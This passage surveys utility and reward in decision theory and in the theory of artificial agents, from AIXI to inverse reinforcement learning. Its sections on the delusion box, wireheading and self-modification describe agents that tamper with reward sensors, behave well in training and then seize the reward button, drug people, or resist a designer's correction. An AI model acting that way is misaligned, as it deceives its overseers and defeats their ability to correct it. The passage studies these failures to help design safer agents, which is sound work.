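The agent maximises U no matter what she does. Only Brown's condition about dilemmas still holds, because a finite set of options always includes one with the highest score. The hypothesis that she maximises something predicts that she will choose an option, but not which one. Fitting U to her past choices doesn't help, because the next set of options will have outcomes with no score yet.

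The theory can again rule out patterns of choice if we limit what the outcomes may include before we look at the choices. Sen's guest could be offered all three slices or any two of them, which makes four possible plates. He has three possible choices from the full plate and two from each of the others, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible patterns. Suppose he prefers bigger slices, but taking the largest slice on the plate always embarrasses him by the same amount. Leaving ties aside, only 5 of the 24 patterns are then possible, whatever the slices are worth to him and however embarrassed he gets. For instance, he can't take the smallest of three slices. And if he leaves the large slice for the middle one on the full plate, he can't take the large slice when the plate holds only those two.

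With the slices worth 3, 2 and 1, he would make the same first two choices whether the penalty was 1.5 or 2.5, taking the middle slice of three and the small slice when offered only the middle and small ones. But if he were offered only the large and small slices, he would take the large one at a penalty of 1.5 (1.5 against 1) and the small one at a penalty of 2.5 (1 against 0.5). Somebody who had seen the first two choices could therefore learn more about the size of the penalty from the third.

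None of this required Broome's judgement about which differences it is rational to care about. A description of someone's preferences can be predictive even if the preferences are foolish. A rule that Herb always loses interest in Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, for example, would let us predict his next order. Broome's limits matter for deciding whether Herb is rational, but for prediction it is enough to fix the domain of the utility function in advance and keep it fixed. People who criticise accounts of artificial agents as empty ask for the same thing.

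We can also test whether "taking the largest slice" belongs in the outcome for the reason we gave. If the guest is being polite, he should take the largest slice when he knows that nobody else will eat any, but if he is superstitious about large slices, he should still leave it on the plate.

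## Utility and reward in the theory of artificial agents, 1995 to 2019

The domain of a utility function is easier to fix in advance for an artificial agent than for Sen's guest, because a designer has to write the function. The designer also has to decide where to put it. She can use it only as her own standard for comparing machines, build it into the machine's program, or supply it from outside as a stream of rewards. Between 1995 and 2019, theorists worked out what a very capable agent would do in each case. They found that some of these agents would have good reasons to tamper with their sensors or rewrite their goals.

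### Utility as the designer's standard

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, put the utility function outside both the agent and its environment. Their environment E has a set of states, a starting state, a function that gives the next state after each action, and a filter that determines what the agent perceives. An agent function f maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. If we put f into E, a history of states follows, which they write as effects(f, E). (They leave out chance to keep the notation simple.) The utility function U scores that history, so the value of the agent is

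V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face averages V over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. Russell and Subramanian call the combination of an environment and a utility function a task environment. The utility function defines the designer's problem. An agent may contain a copy of it but doesn't need to.

One of their examples is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and drops each letter into a bin. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If an answer counts only when it arrives within 6 seconds, the best program runs the five-second procedure, and if the limit is 8 seconds, it runs the seven-second one. Neither program has to include the limit or calculate a utility, because the designer has already used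 both to choose the procedure.

Russell and Subramanian place deadlines mainly in the utility function, although a deadline looks like a fact about the environment. A machine can often do the same thing a second after a deadline as a second before it, with the same physical result, and only the score differs. They compare a deadline to a starter's pistol, which is the same kind of event except that the actions that count come after it rather than before.

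### Goals in the rules of a game

General game playing, a competition for computer programs that began in 2005, seems to include the players' values in the rules of the game. Each program receives formally written rules for a game that its programmers have never seen, and has to play without human help. The rules give the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move and when the game ends. They also give each player a goal score from 0 to 100 in the final positions.

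But "X scores 100 for three in a row" is a fact about noughts and crosses, just as turn-taking is. A program that reads this line still needs an instruction to choose the moves that raise its own score. If the programmer changed "highest" to "lowest" in that instruction, the program would use the same description of the game to try to lose, as a father might against his four-year-old. The description is a game form in Gibbard's sense, with points as the outcomes instead of years in prison, and it is compatible with any attitude to the points.

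### AIXI and its rewards

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) addresses the problem that, outside special cases, we know neither the environment nor the utility function in advance. His theoretical agent, AIXI, deals with the unknown environment by considering every environment that a computer program could produce. It deals with the unknown utility function by receiving a numerical reward. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. Its task is to maximise the sum of the rewards over a lifetime of m cycles.

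If the agent knew the true probabilities of its inputs, which Hutter calls μ, this would be Bellman's calculation with whole histories in place of states. AIXI replaces μ with a general-purpose set of probabilities, ξ, based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. The weight of a history h is

ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over the programs q that fit h

where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and a program fits h if it produces all the inputs in h when given the actions. Short programs therefore count for more. Suppose only two programs still fit what the agent has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), so the agent considers the shorter one four times as probable. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling a lever and the longer one predicts 0, the expected reward is 0.8.

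AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum in

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) × [ r + V(h, a, o, r) ], summed over the inputs (o, r)

with V = 0 after the last cycle. No computer could run it, because no program can work out ξ exactly. Hutter describes a version with limits on time and program length that a computer could run in principle, although its computing time grows exponentially with the permitted length.

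The equation has the same form as Bellman's, but r now comes from the environment. In Bellman's problem of the worn machine, the owner specified the value of each day's running. In AIXI, the same program q that predicts the observations also predicts the rewards. AIXI's utility function is always the sum of those rewards. What people want is part of the environment, in the heads of those who give the rewards, and AIXI has to learn about it just as it learns about gravity. Hutter intended this. He expected humans to be the environment that the agent communicates with, and he wanted them to "dictate what is good and what is wrong".

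Suppose the programmers press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, points out that taking control of the button is a better way to get rewards than working out what the programmers want. It adds that such a system might behave well throughout its training and seize control of the button afterwards.

### The delusion box

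In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this problem by giving agents like AIXI a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent's senses. The box initially changes nothing. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment and a program to the box, and the program can change the environment's output in any way before the agent receives it.

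Ring and Orseau considered four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it gets utility for | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each input | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Inputs that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those inputs |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next input correctly | Yes, to make its inputs predictable |
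| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently, because the box hides the real environment |

They present these results as arguments rather than proofs. The one for the reinforcement-learning agent goes as follows. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Rewards are at most 1. Using the box is worth at least P × 1, since it produces the full reward if it exists. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent would get the full reward for honest work in every world without a box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

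P > P × r̄ + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work brings an average of 0.7, the threshold is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. An agent that keeps exploring a world with a box will eventually become more certain than that.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. Its utility halves with every step it waits. If the box could show it the goal in two steps, and reaching the goal without the box would take five, then using the box is worth at least P × 1/4 and working without it is worth 1/32. The agent should therefore use the box once P is above 1/8.

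Suppose the mail sorter has a sensor that reports the share of letters in the right bins. Honest sorting gets 70% of them right. The machine could instead tamper with the sensor so that it always shows 100%, and then drop letters into ten bins at random.

| Action | Reading on the sensor | Share of letters in the right bins |
|---|---|---|
| Sort honestly | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tamper and drop letters at random | 1.0 | 0.1 |

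A machine whose utility is the sensor reading tampers, because tampering gives a reading of 1.0 and sorting gives 0.7. A machine whose utility is the share of letters in the right bins, as estimated by its own model of the sorting office, sorts the letters, since that gives 0.7 and tampering gives 0.1. Both machines can have the same rulebook and predict every number in the table. "Delusion" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what the first machine does. It needs no false beliefs to tamper, because its utility function is defined over the reading, and tampering does raise the reading.

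Ring and Orseau compare this with drug use, but note that the reinforcement-learning agent keeps its ability to reason and can leave its other observations unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace those observations too, so they can no longer see their real environment.

They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. An agent that has set its own reward to 1 cannot increase it further, but it could still lose the program that keeps the reward there. In a simplified case where the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing, they argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is its own survival. It would therefore still monitor the outside world closely, but not for the task its designer intended.

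### Scoring plans with the utility function itself

This kind of tampering is usually called wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected food to activate a wire to the pleasure centres of their brains. Daniel Dewey proposed a way to avoid it in 2011. *Embedded Agency* explains his idea by imagining that the designer puts the reward button inside the agent, as a box that issues rewards based on what is happening. An agent that tries to get high output from the box has a reason to break into it. Dewey's alternative, which he called an observation-utility maximiser, uses the current box to score the expected results of each plan. The plan "break into the box and set it to maximum" then gets a low score, because the box that scores it is still unbroken.

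This requires a utility function that the designer can write down, and usually she can't. Dewey therefore gave the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how probable each one is, given the history so far. A history h is worth

Σ P(U | h) × U(h), summed over the utility functions U in the pool

Suppose a drone fetching a sandwich assigns a probability of 0.6 to the customer wanting ham and 0.4 to her wanting cheese. The right sandwich is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and stopping to ask subtracts 0.1. Buying ham without asking is worth 0.6. Asking and then buying the right sandwich is worth 0.9, but only if the drone scores each future with the probabilities it will have after hearing the answer. If it used its present probabilities throughout, buying cheese after she asked for it would count as only 0.4. Asking would then be worth at most 0.5, the value of asking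 and then buying ham regardless of her answer.

In this design, the agent scores its plans with values it will only have later. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the design still avoids the usual form of the problem in which an agent chooses values that are easy to satisfy. The rule P(U | h) determines which events count as evidence about what the customer wants, and the agent can't change that rule by changing its hardware. If the drone overwrites its memory with "any sandwich will do", that is another event in the history, and a sensible rule doesn't treat it as evidence about the customer. The whole sum is a single utility function over histories, which stays the same while the drone learns.

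For an agent designed to satisfy people's wishes, it can be easier to change the people. *Embedded Agency* describes a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. If the agent's goal is to satisfy whatever people want at the time, it might give them the drug because their wishes would then be so easy to satisfy.

### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed to calculate utility in two steps. In the first, the agent looks for the program that best explains its history of actions and observations:

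q₀ = the program q that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q)

where ρ(q) is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. This program is the agent's learned rulebook, and it can include things the agent has never observed directly. In the second step, the agent scores the states in the model, weighted by how probable they are given its history:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u₀(h, z), summed over the possible histories z of the model's internal states

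Hibbard motivates this with the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges them to be reasonably happy. Watching a film won't affect this judgement, because he knows the film is make-believe.

His argument that such an agent would leave the delusion box alone rests on two small examples. In one, the environment randomly sets a variable to true or false every fourth step. The agent observes the variable through a sensor, which it can override to show anything. It scores 1 each time its guess from the previous step matches the variable. With a working sensor, the agent can guess right on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps overriding the sensor, it has to guess blindly and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. If the designer had instead scored its guesses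 against the sensor's reading, the agent could have made the sensor agree with every guess and scored 1 each time.

The example also shows how an agent could learn that the reading and the variable are different things. When it overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the reading returns to its earlier value. Something other than the reading must have stored that value, so the shortest program that explains the history has to include a hidden variable.

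The agent protects its sensor because it needs the information. Hibbard notes that once the agent has an accurate model of an environment without randomness, it can predict everything and no longer gains anything from looking. Its utility function then gives it no reason either to keep the sensor working or to override it.

A larger drawback is that the designer has to write the utility function before she knows what model the agent will learn. She has to describe what she cares about, for example "John Smith is healthy", and rely on the agent to find something in its model that fits. If nothing fits, the agent either fails or keeps searching. Mistakes in the model can also do more harm than wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it.

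### Changing one's own utility function

Besides using a delusion box to alter its observations, an agent might change its own utility function. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would avoid this, because its present goals are more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that the argument holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

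In one model of self-modification, each of an agent's actions consists of what it does in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. For example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a command instead of a move.

Let u be the agent's present utility function and u′ the one it will have after the action. Let π be its present policy, and π′ the policy it will follow after the action. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to calculate Q, the value of an action:

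Hedonistic: Q = E[ u′(h) + γ × V(h, π) ]

Ignorant: Q = E[ u(h) + γ × V(h, π) ]

Realistic: Q = E[ u(h) + γ × V(h, π′) ]

Here E is the expected value, h is the history after the action, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value of everything that follows, calculated the same way. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games when it chooses moves in order to win, and 5% once it is indifferent between moves. We can score a single game and ignore discounting.

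| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of using the bug | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.05 | Keeps its utility function |

The hedonistic agent scores its future with the utility function it will have at that time. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a function that always returns 1 is therefore optimal for it in any environment. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the switch gives a total discounted utility of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most any policy could achieve.

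The ignorant agent has the right values but misunderstands the rules. It scores games by whether it wins them, but predicts that it will keep playing as it does now even if it changes what it wants. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may seriously damage itself by accident. Designers who think of the agent as separate from its environment are likely to build this kind of agent, because its model of the world then leaves out the effects of its actions on itself.

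The realistic agent correctly predicts that it would lose interest in winning, and it judges that future by its present wish to win. If its initial policy is optimal, every later policy it actually adopts also chooses actions that are optimal under the original utility function. Hibbard proved a similar result in 2012, but he assumed that an agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Under that assumption, even an ignorant agent is safe, because it never sees rewriting itself as an improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption and let the agent break ties in any way.

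Their proof doesn't rely on a penalty for self-modification, and they see this as an advantage. An agent may have good reasons to change its own code, for example to make it run faster without changing what it does. It would be hard to write a utility function that allowed such changes and punished all others.

The theorem does assume that the agent knows exactly how each of its actions would change it. The agent also protects whatever utility function the designer wrote, including a bad one. If the designer tries to correct a mistake in it, a realistic agent will resist, because the correction would lead to a future that scores lower by its present function. Armstrong's method of utility indifference was meant to remove such incentives. A realistic agent may also stop itself from learning if the designer had planned to update its utility function as it learned. The sandwich drone has no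 reason to do this, because its utility function covers all histories in advance and nobody has to replace it.

The theorem doesn't cover sensors. The chess agent could keep its utility function and alter the program that reports the results of its games. Similarly, a realistic mail sorter whose utility is the sensor reading would protect that utility function and tamper with the sensor.

### When the model changes

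With model-based utility, the sorter's goal concerns letters rather than readings, but its utility function is defined in terms of its model. In 2011 Peter de Blanc described what happens when an agent replaces its model with a better one and its utility function refers to things that the new model doesn't contain. He called this an ontological crisis, since an ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist.

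Suppose a delivery robot's model has two states for a parcel, delivered (worth 1) and not delivered (worth 0). A new model, which predicts complaints much better, has four: in the customer's hands, with a neighbour, on the doorstep and still in the van. The old utility function has no entry for "on the doorstep". An engineer could translate it by deciding how far each new state counts as delivered, such as 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, but neither the new model nor the old function contains those numbers. If the doorstep counts for 0.5, a robot with a 0.6 chance of finding the customer at home on a second visit should try again. If it counts for 0.7, the robot should leave the parcel. Improving the robot's model therefore also requires the engineer to make a decision about its values.

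In this example, the new states subdivide an old one. A robot built to minimise the release of phlogiston would face a harder problem after learning modern chemistry, because nothing in its new model would correspond to phlogiston.

New physics seldom causes people this problem. *Embedded Agency* gives much the same reason as Demski, that what we value isn't defined in terms of particles. But that doesn't settle what should happen to our values if we change a high-level model, one that contains things like tables and chairs. Hibbard's agent can search a new model for something that fits the designer's description. That may work for John Smith, whom we can describe in many ways, but probably less well for "delivered".

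In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) asks where an agent's list of states comes from. In principle, an agent that already had explicit values and expectations could use them to work out which distinctions between states are worth making. Aronowitz argues that humans don't work this way, and that our valuing is partly based on how we divide up the possibilities. If that is right, a person who learns to see a situation in new terms may also come to value it differently, without a separate change of values.

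### Agents inside their environments

*Embedded Agency* illustrates its main objection to theories like AIXI with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he affects only through the controller and observes only on the screen, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than her environment, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same material as everything else in it. AIXI is like Alexei because it is outside its environment and has much more computing power than anything in it.

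A complete rulebook for Emmy's world would have to include Emmy and the rulebook in her head. This can make an accurate rulebook impossible. Suppose she wants to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at her map and then build the road somewhere else. Whatever she draws will be wrong, even though the road itself is ordinary. Hutter's Turing machines avoid such cases because the agent and the environment each have a private working space that the other can't read.

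It is also harder for Emmy to say what would follow from each of her actions. An agent that knows its own program may be able to work out what it is going to do. If it is certain to take action a, it gives every alternative b a probability of zero, and the usual formula for what follows from b requires it to divide by zero:

P(o | b) = P(o and b) / P(b)

The five-and-ten problem shows that logic doesn't necessarily help. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either $5 or $10. It looks for proofs about what it would get for each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would leave it with more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let X be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

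1. If there were a proof of X, the agent would find it and take the $5.
2. X would then be true. The agent would indeed get $5, and it would not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.
3. So a proof of X would make X true, and the agent can work this out from its own program.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if we can prove that a proof of X would make X true, then we can prove X.

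If the agent searches for long enough, it therefore finds a proof of X and takes the $5. It lacks a usable account of what would happen if it did something that it isn't going to do, although nothing is wrong with its utility function and every statement it has proved is true.

An agent that sometimes acts at random can learn from experience what happens when it takes an action it would not otherwise choose. But an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken out of habit. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single unpredictable theft might not keep her from getting the job, but a settled tendency to steal would.

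People looking at these problems from outside can easily see that the agent should take the $10. *Embedded Agency* attributes this to the way we set the problems up. When we ask how a different agent would do in the same situation, we have already divided the world into an agent and an environment where other agents could take its place, and this division is most of what makes the answer easy to see. Russell and Subramanian's V(f, E) makes the same division, since it is defined for any f that we put into E. The designer of a mail sorter can do this because she is outside the sorting office and can swap one program for another. The program running in the sorter can't compare itself with its replacements in this way, and its utility function, if it has one, is stored in a machine that somebody could open.

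## Learning rules and rewards separately, 1999 to 2025

The designer of a mail sorter seldom programs every decision herself. More often, the machine learns by trial and error from a reward function. She then needs to know whether she can change the rewards without spoiling what the machine has learned about its surroundings, and whether rewards that work in one place will work in another.

### Reward shaping

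Suppose a delivery robot starts three streets from its customer, and its only reward is 10 for handing over the parcel. While it is still moving at random, it may wander for hours before it earns that reward. The designer could help by adding a bonus of 1 for every move that takes the robot a street closer. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the customer is then worth about 12.8. But the robot can go one street forward and one street back forever, collecting the bonus on every other move. That is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, so a robot that learns to maximize its reward will never deliver the parcel.

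Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. Then add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding up the discounted bonuses along a history gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so they cancel. (If the history ends, its last state must have a potential of zero.) The total depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This holds for any rulebook P, because P only affects how likely each history is, and the terms cancel within every history.

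For the delivery robot, let Φ be minus the number of streets left to go. Moving from three streets away to two now earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and moving back earns −0.97. These bonuses add exactly 3 to the total reward for both going straight to the customer and shuttling forever, bringing the totals to 12.8 and 3 respectively. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential.

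*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that a designer who doesn't know the environment's rules has no other safe kind of bonus. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the rewards may make a worse policy look best, except multiplying them all by a positive number.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners. One receives the shaping bonuses, while the other instead starts with the potentials built into its estimates of how much each action is worth. Both make the same updates throughout learning. So the potential works like a first guess about how promising each state is, which experience can later correct.

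### Rewards recovered from behaviour

The freedom to add a potential helps designers write rewards but makes rewards harder to infer. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find a reward function that explains an expert's behaviour. Its users hope to recover what the expert wants and then pursue it in another setting. But if adding a potential never changes the best policy, they can't tell from the expert's behaviour which potential, if any, the recovered function contains.

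In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine explain how this can go wrong when the rules change. Suppose a robot must turn left or right. In training, left leads to the customer's door, right leads to a dead end, and the true reward is 10 for being at the door. An inverse method might instead recover the following function.

| | True reward | Recovered reward |
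|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | 0 |
| Turning right | 0 | −10 |
| Being at the door | 10 | 0 |
| Being at the dead end | 0 | 0 |

Both functions favour turning left by 10 points, so the expert's behaviour fits both. Then someone moves a wall, so that right leads to the door and left to the dead end. The true reward now favours right, but the recovered reward still favours left, because it penalises turning right and gives no reward for reaching the customer.

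The recovered function is the true reward plus a potential of 10 at the start, 10 at the door and 0 at the dead end (ignoring discounting). The shaping theorem holds under any rulebook, provided that the bonus depends on the state the robot reaches. The recovered function ties the bonus to the turn, based on where that turn led under the old rulebook, so the theorem does not cover it once the rulebook changes. In symbols, the function contains Φ(T(s, a)), where T is the old rulebook.

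When an action's result depends on chance, a recovered reward can absorb the rules in another way, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls S′-redistribution. The rewards for the action's possible results can change as long as its expected reward stays the same, and the reward for a result that never happens can be anything. At the fork in dry weather, U1 gives 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, so the cut is worth 9 and the road 6. Another function could give 0 for arriving on time, 90 for arriving late by the cut, and 15 for arriving late by the road. The values would be the same, because the cut is worth 0.1 × 90 = 9 and the road 0.4 × 15 = 6. When it rains, the robot is late half the time by the cut, so the cut's value under the second function rises to 45 and a robot with that function chooses the muddy cut.

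### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a recovered reward r′ disentangled, with respect to the true reward r and a set of rulebooks, if r′ and r lead to the same optimal policy under every rulebook in the set. They prove that r′ is disentangled for all rulebooks under three conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- The recovered reward also depends only on the current state, and produces an optimal policy under the training rules.
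- The training rules link every state to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

In their setting, the expert picks each action with a probability that rises with its value. Her policy therefore reveals the differences between the values of the actions in each state, but says nothing about a constant added to all of them. If r′ explains the same policy as r, then for some function f

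r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s)

Neither r′(s) nor r(s) depends on the action, so the average of f over the next state can't depend on it either. If each action has a definite result, f must be equal for all the states that s can lead to. The links extend this equality to every state, so r′ differs from r only by a constant.

A town where streets and junctions strictly alternate, so that no place leads to both in one step, shows why the links matter. With γ = 0.9, we could add 0.9 to the reward on streets and subtract 1 at junctions. A robot that starts on a street gains 0.9, then loses a discounted 0.9 at the next junction, and this pattern repeats, so the total change is zero whatever route it takes. If the rules later allow parking, which nobody wanted the robot to do, staying on one street forever earns an extra 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

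The theorem seems to need a further condition when the results of actions are uncertain. Suppose that, in each state, every action leads to the same lottery over next states. The expert's choices then don't affect which state comes next, so any state-only reward fits them, even if the lotteries link all the states.

Fu and colleagues built the restriction into an algorithm called AIRL. It trains a network to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, while the learner tries to make them indistinguishable. The network's score is g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). In the training environment, h can absorb any potential, which leaves g as a reward to use in other environments.

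They first tried this on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. A version whose reward could depend only on the state recovered the true reward up to a constant and produced optimal behaviour after they changed the transition probabilities. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than random after the change.

In a second test, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a maze. It had to go left around a wall during training and right during the test. Only AIRL with state-only rewards reached the goal consistently. The other learned rewards still favored the old path, which the wall now blocked.

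In the third test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy copied from the expert by an imitation method | −58.8 |
| Reward from an earlier inverse method, states and actions | −44.8 |
| Reward from an earlier inverse method, states only | −43.4 |
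| Reward from AIRL, states only | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With the reward from AIRL, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which no expert had demonstrated, but it scored less than half of what it achieved with the true reward. On a standard running task without transfer, AIRL scored 891.9 when its rewards could depend only on the state and 1,839.8 without that restriction.

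A state-only reward can't express a preference about how the robot does something unless the state records it. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, consider the state-only requirement too strict. Their method lets the reward depend on actions, but first compresses each pair of state and action into a summary that keeps as little information as possible about the environment's rules. They report that in four simulated tasks with changed rules, their method learned rewards closer to the true ones than the best existing methods of this kind did. Their evidence is experimental, whereas Fu and colleagues also have a theorem for the state-only case.

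### Planners and rewards

All these methods assume that the expert is good at getting what she wants, apart from random noise, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether behaviour can reveal both a person's rewards and her irrationality in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of her skill, biases and false beliefs, and her observed policy is π = p(R). The paper assumes that the observer already knows her whole policy and the environment's true rules, so observing her further would add no information.

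For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If p picks the action with the highest expected reward, −p picks the action with the lowest. In dry weather, a robot that maximises U2 compares 4 for the cut with 6 for the road and takes the road. A robot that minimises −U2 compares −4 with −6 and also takes the road. During the roadworks, when U2 gives the cut 4 and the road 3, both robots switch to the cut. They act the same way in every environment we could build, even though U2 rewards sparing the flowers and −U2 rewards crushing them.

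We would normally dismiss the perverse robot because it seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that intuition by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair that fits the policy can generate it, since one only has to run the planner on the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are nearly that simple:

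- A planner that ignores rewards and always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- The previous planner and reward, both with their signs reversed.

The pair that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does fits any behaviour, just as utility maximisation does when outcomes can include the choice itself. These absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit. Reversing both signs in the true pair also makes the program only slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity can't reliably distinguish a person's aims from their opposites.

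The proofs require a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, since someone could always design a language that gives a favourite answer the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how biased people are in each situation. In one experiment they cite, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of the planner would have to explain why the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine.

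Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function remains possible, so any policy a helper adopts could be very damaging. Under some reward function, that policy has at least half of the greatest possible regret, where regret is the expected reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one.

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. A weak assumption, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, is enough to exclude the perverse robot. Deciding how much of someone's overspending is a mistake takes much stronger assumptions, and people disagree about those.

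### Successor features

A designer can avoid inferring rewards by supplying them herself. She may still want the machine to reuse what it has learned when the rewards change. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, do this by splitting each reward into features φ of what happens and weights w for how much each feature matters:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

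The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The successor features ψ are the total discounted features that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows policy π. Since the weights are the same at every step, they come out of the sum:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

where Q is the expected total reward. In the delivery robot's case, the features are arriving on time and damaging the flowers. In dry weather, ψ is (0.9, 1) for the cut and (0.6, 0) for the road.

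| Weights (on time, damage) | Cut | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 9 | 6 | Cut |
| (10, −5) | 4 | 6 | Road |
| (20, −5) | 13 | 12 | Cut |

The weights (10, 0) give U1, (10, −5) give U2, and (20, −5) give the utility function for when the robot carries urgent medicine. To switch between them, the robot only has to redo one multiplication, without relearning anything about mud or traffic.

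When a task has several steps, ψ also depends on what the robot does later. Suppose the robot passes two forks, each with a parcel to deliver. The first fork is the one described earlier. At the second, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.9 if the robot takes the cut and 0.8 if it takes the road. A robot trained with weights (10, 0) learned to take the cut at both forks, and one trained with (10, −5) learned to take the road at both. With new weights of (10, −2), both policies are worth 14.

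Barreto and colleagues combine old policies by picking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. At the first fork, cutting and then following the careful policy has features of (1.7, 1), which are worth 17 − 2 = 15. No other combination of a first move and an old policy is worth more than 14, so the robot cuts. At the second fork, the road is worth 8 and the cut 7, so it takes the road. It gets 15 in total, more than it would with either old policy. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this method never does worse than any of the old policies. They also prove a limit on how far it can fall short of the best policy for the new weights, and this limit shrinks as the new weights get closer to weights the agent has trained on.

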